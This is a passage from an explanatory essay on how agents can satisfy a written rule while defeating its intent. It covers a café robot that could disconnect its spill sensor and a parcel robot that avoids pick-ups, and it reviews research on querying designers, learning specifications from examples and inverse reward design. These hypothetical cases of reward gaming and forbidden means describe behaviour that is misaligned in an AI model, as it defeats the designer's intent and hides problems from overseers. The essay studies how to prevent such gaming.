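A better label would help, since the owner cares about spills, not reports. But some device has to produce the label, and a robot could also prevent spills by means the owner would forbid, such as taking cups away from customers who seem likely to spill. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a consequentialist reward as one that depends only on the outcome and not on how it came about. If the outcome is "no report", careful driving and disconnecting the sensor earn the same reward. The designer could specify the outcome in more detail, as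 "no report, and the sensor connected", but would first have to know which means to exclude.

Limits on how an agent may prevent requests also protect other people's ability to make them. The repair firm's service desk is allowed to reduce fault reports by maintaining the machines well, but not by leaving the phone off the hook.

### A question for the designer

The most direct way to find out is to ask the designer, "Would you accept a rule that forbids the trigger?" The question should cover only triggers that the agent can prevent. Otherwise the café owner might say no just because customers spill drinks too.

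A yes means the designer doesn't need the trigger to occur, so avoiding it isn't gaming in itself. It doesn't show that the designer dislikes the trigger, because an owner who doesn't mind whether the robot moves a chair might also sign. Nor does it establish how the agent may avoid the trigger or what it may sacrifice to do so. Someone who signs "never spill" is probably picturing a robot that drives carefully, not one that leaves the floor unwashed.

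If the warehouse owner says no, a robot that never picks up a parcel is gaming the rule. Some refusals may still be acceptable, because the same owner may not want the robot to pick up a parcel that is leaking acid. An owner can also say no because of the drawbacks of avoiding the trigger. The café owner, for example, might refuse to sign because a strict ban would keep the bucket in the cupboard. Asking "Would you sign if avoiding the trigger had no drawbacks?" separates that objection from how the owner ranks the outcomes themselves.

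"Yes, unless" is usually the most informative answer. "Yes, unless the floor goes unwashed" limits what the agent may sacrifice to prevent a request, and "yes, unless it hides the spills" limits how it may prevent one. The answer settles only the cases the designer names. The designer can then write the stated intent into the specification, though an exception may itself become a loophole, as it did for the late tram.

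### Software that asks questions

Asking the designer settles only the questions that someone thinks to ask. In *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019) call a specification complete if every system that satisfies it matches the user's intent. They conclude that nobody can define completeness formally, because it depends on that intent. They suggest that synthesis tools show users which choices a specification left open, for example with a "skeleton", a diagram that marks each output as true, false or undecided. For the arbiter with two clients, the skeleton puts a question mark on the tool's decision to serve the first client before the second. A skeleton for the parcel robot would put one on the decision to pick up a parcel.

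Even when the designer's intent is known, it can be hard to write down correctly. To discourage arbiters that grant access without a request, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest changing "if there is a request, a grant eventually follows" to "if and only if". Read literally, the new rule forbids all grants after any step without a request. No arbiter can satisfy it, because a client may wait before making a request, which then requires a grant.

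Language models can now question users in plain English. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built *ClarifySTL*, a system that questions engineers about a requirement before translating it into signal temporal logic. It first looks for missing times, numbers or conditions. It then drafts several possible formulas, translates them back into English and compares them with the original to find what needs clarifying. Their example is a requirement that if one signal exceeds 0.2, a second will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how far the second signal should decrease and when the 30 seconds begin. In a human evaluation, it clarified 93.8% of defective requirements.

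However, the last step of the example is wrong. The user answers that the 30 seconds begin when the first signal exceeds 0.2, but the final formula checks the second signal during the first 30 seconds of the run, even if the first signal doesn't exceed 0.2 until much later.

The system also checks only for the information needed to fill in a formula, which is too narrow for our purpose. "If there is a spill, mop it up within 60 seconds" has a condition, a response and a deadline, so the system would treat it as complete and not ask whether the owner minds spills. A language model could easily ask that too, but someone would have to add it to the list of things to check.

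### Showing the designer examples

Designers can often judge a robot's behaviour more easily than they can judge a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes software that starts with all the formulas up to a certain size that fit the examples so far. It finds a run that satisfies one of these formulas but violates another, asks the user whether the run is acceptable, and deletes every formula inconsistent with the answer. It can also ask for a hint in plain language, such as whether something required is missing.

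In one example, a robot must follow each pick-up with a delivery before it picks up anything else. A simulated user rejects the run "pick-up, pick-up, delivery", which rules out a looser version of the rule. The software finds the right formula after 16 labelled runs with a hint, or 20 without one.

Roy and Huang tested 36 target rules. When the software compared all the remaining candidates, it always found a formula equivalent to the target. It started with ten labelled runs and needed an average of 6.2 more if it could show any sequence of events, or 2.5 more if it could show only runs possible in a given environment. Wrong hints did no harm when the software used them only to decide which formulas to compare first. When it used them to narrow the search, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

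These labels would help with the parcel robot. Shown a busy day without any pick-ups, the warehouse owner would call it unacceptable, and the software would discard the bare response rule. They wouldn't reveal the café owner's ranking, because the owner accepts both a day without spills and a day on which the robot mops one up promptly. To find out which is better, the software has to show two runs and ask the owner to choose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes inferring a reward from choices of this kind. Three comparisons would cover the three things we need to know about the café:

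| Run A | Run B | What the choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| no spill, floor washed | spill mopped up, floor washed | the ranking |
| no spill, floor unwashed | spill mopped up, floor washed | whether avoiding a spill is worth an unwashed floor |
| sensor disconnected, no report | sensor connected, report, spill mopped up | whether disconnecting the sensor is allowed |

The designer can judge only the runs that the software shows. In Roy and Huang's taxi task, every delivery requires an earlier pick-up, so the software cannot distinguish "deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger, then deliver them". Likewise, if the software's model of the café has no plug that the robot can reach, the software will never show the designer a run in which the robot disconnects the sensor.

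Random tests can also miss rare cases. A quicker version of the software, which compared only three candidates at a time, often stopped at a wrong formula. In the given environments, 300 random test runs exposed only 21 of 135 such errors, because the wrong formulas rarely disagreed with the right ones. Random tests could easily miss the same kind of error in a rule about a rare trigger.

### Learning obligations by watching others

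The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main ways to obtain a temporal-logic specification. Somebody can state it, or software can learn it from examples of good and perhaps bad behaviour. Learning it from examples can help when the designer isn't available to answer questions.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) tested this on simulated agents that collect apples near a river. Each obligation has a precondition, a postcondition and a deadline, so it is a response rule with a time limit. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

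A newcomer watches three experienced agents for 300 steps and considers 68 possible rules. For each rule, it calculates how likely the others' actions would be if they were obeying it while pursuing their own rewards. It then applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a candidate rule that predicted those actions better than its rivals did. The newcomer adopts a rule when its probability reaches 95%.

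With five rules in force, the newcomer found 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the rules it adopted were among those five. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones, for instance by setting a different pollution level. The newcomer gave the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner a probability of only about 40%, probably because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay them and often failed.

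The newcomer also wrongly concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted. Regular cleaning kept the pollution below that level, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call this an accidentally fulfilled prohibition. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) reports similar false prohibitions for states that agents couldn't reach because of other rules. Its method also doesn't cover contrary-to-duty obligations, so it couldn't represent the café owner's wish that the robot avoid spills but mop up any that occur.

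Even a newcomer that learned every obligation correctly would know that cleaners clean dirty rivers but not whether they would prefer the rivers to stay clean. Oldenburg and Tan's model also assumes that agents ignore an obligation until something triggers it. If an agent deliberately avoided a trigger, the newcomer could attribute this only to a separate prohibition or to the agent's other interests.

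### Learning a task from demonstrations

Someone trying to demonstrate a task should provide clearer evidence than agents going about their business. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) used six demonstrations on a small grid. The task was to reach a recharging tile within ten steps and avoid lava. An agent that stepped in water also had to visit a drying tile before recharging. Each move had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping to the left. One demonstration failed because of slips, but it was not labeled as a failure.

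The software calculated how likely the demonstrations were under several candidate tasks. These are four of them, with natural logarithms relative to random movement:

| Candidate task | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| recharge | 5 |
| recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| recharge, avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | 27 |

Adding the drying rule to "recharge and avoid lava" raises the figure by 23, which makes the demonstrations about ten billion times as likely. Only six runs therefore provide strong evidence for a conditional rule. But "never step in water" wasn't among the candidates, so the experiment couldn't show whether the demonstrator minded getting wet.

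An earlier method, from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), helps to explain when a run without the trigger counts as evidence for a rule. It compares how often the demonstrator satisfies the rule with how often random actions would. If the demonstrator always satisfies it and random actions would do so 10% of the time, each demonstration makes the rule ten times as likely relative to random behaviour. If random actions would satisfy it 95% of the time, because the trigger rarely occurs, ten demonstrations make it only about 1.7 times as likely. If the trigger can't occur, random actions always satisfy the rule, so the demonstrations provide no evidence for it.

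### How much does a missing trigger show?

The same reasoning applies to the designer's ranking. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a robot starts with even odds between two hypotheses. Either the trigger is a hazard or it is a step in the task. A demonstration lacks the trigger with probability 0.9 if it is a hazard and 0.1 if it is a task step. The robot then sees two independent demonstrations without the trigger:

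- probability of this evidence if the trigger is a hazard: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- probability of this evidence if it is a task step: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The odds are now 81 to 1, so the probability of "hazard" is 0.81 ÷ 0.82, or about 99%. A third demonstration that included the trigger would reduce it to 90%.

But perhaps the trigger was never available. If the demonstrator walked past an empty parcel shelf both times, there would be no pick-up under either hypothesis, and the odds would stay even. The robot may not know whether the shelf was empty. If it was either empty both times or full both times, the result depends on how likely the robot thinks each possibility is:

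| Chance that the trigger was unavailable | Probability of "hazard" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 50% |

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she doesn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper ones concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In their simulations, the median error didn't affect the robot's performance, but the worst kind led it to infer the opposite of what the person wanted. A robot that assumes the shelf was full could make a similar mistake about parcels.

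The robot may also be unsure what happened in a demonstration, for instance whether a splash on the floor counted as a spill. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this kind of uncertainty.

Even at 99%, the robot would know only the likely ranking. It couldn't tell from two days of careful mopping how much cleaning the owner would give up to prevent a spill, or whether it may unplug a sensor that the demonstrator never touched.

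### The written rule as evidence

The rule the designer wrote is also evidence of intent. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot treat a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to travel over grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so the reward gives lava an arbitrary value.

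The robot works out which true objectives would have made Alice's reward a good choice in the places she had in mind. It treats objectives that lead to the same behaviour there as equally likely. Those places had no lava, so an objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, and the robot remains uncertain about lava. In a simulated world, a robot that planned cautiously under this uncertainty went round the lava, while one that took the reward literally drove through it.

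The archive and the shop with the same door rule could be in a similar position. Suppose the archivist and the shopkeeper both test their robots in a simulator where only people open the door, and in both tests the robot closes it behind them. When the robot later gets control of the lock, the written rule and the successful tests are equally consistent with "keep the door shut" and "let people in".

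Caution is enough for the lava, because a short detour does little harm even if Alice doesn't mind lava, but not for the door, because a locked door harms the shopkeeper's business and an open one harms the archivist's papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that an uncertain robot could ask for help, which is the better choice for the door.

### What if the designer has no settled intent?

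Designers may have no settled intent about cases they never imagined. If so, there may be no fact about whether they would endorse a particular way of avoiding the trigger. So far we have assumed that such a fact exists. Roy and Huang's simulated user knows the target rule and labels every run accordingly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice has a true objective that she failed to write down.

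Designers' other wishes often show what they would want in a case they never considered. Alice never thought about lava, but if asked, she would immediately say that the robot should avoid it, because she doesn't want to lose the robot. The café owner may never have thought about the sensor's plug, but could easily say that the robot should leave it alone.

The manager's intent is harder to find out if someone brings the courier firm a box of live bees. The manager would like the fee but worries that the bees will escape, and might answer differently depending on which the question mentions first. Asking the manager then prompts a decision rather than revealing an existing intent.

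Software that treats such an answer as a discovery can go wrong. Roy and Huang's method deletes every formula that contradicts a label, so one hasty label could eliminate the rule the manager later settles on. Users may answer "unsure" to some of the method's plain-language questions, but they must label each run as acceptable or not. Roy and Huang leave unreliable labels and tests with human users to future work.

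Until the manager decides, a robot that refuses the bees is neither avoiding a hazard nor gaming the rule, because the firm's wishes don't support either verdict. Clear cases are unaffected, and the parcel robot that never leaves its charging bay is still useless. The manager's decision, once made, applies to the next box of bees and doesn't turn the earlier refusal into gaming.

Oldenburg and Tan suggest that systems could follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new rules when that is worth the effort, as people seem to do. Kress-Gazit and Torfah likewise expect designers to complete a specification in stages. A robot can leave an unfamiliar case to the designer if waiting does little harm, as when the bees can stay on the counter while somebody phones the manager. But a swimmer who needs a float can't wait, so the rescue service has to decide before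 the drone takes off whether losing the float is acceptable.
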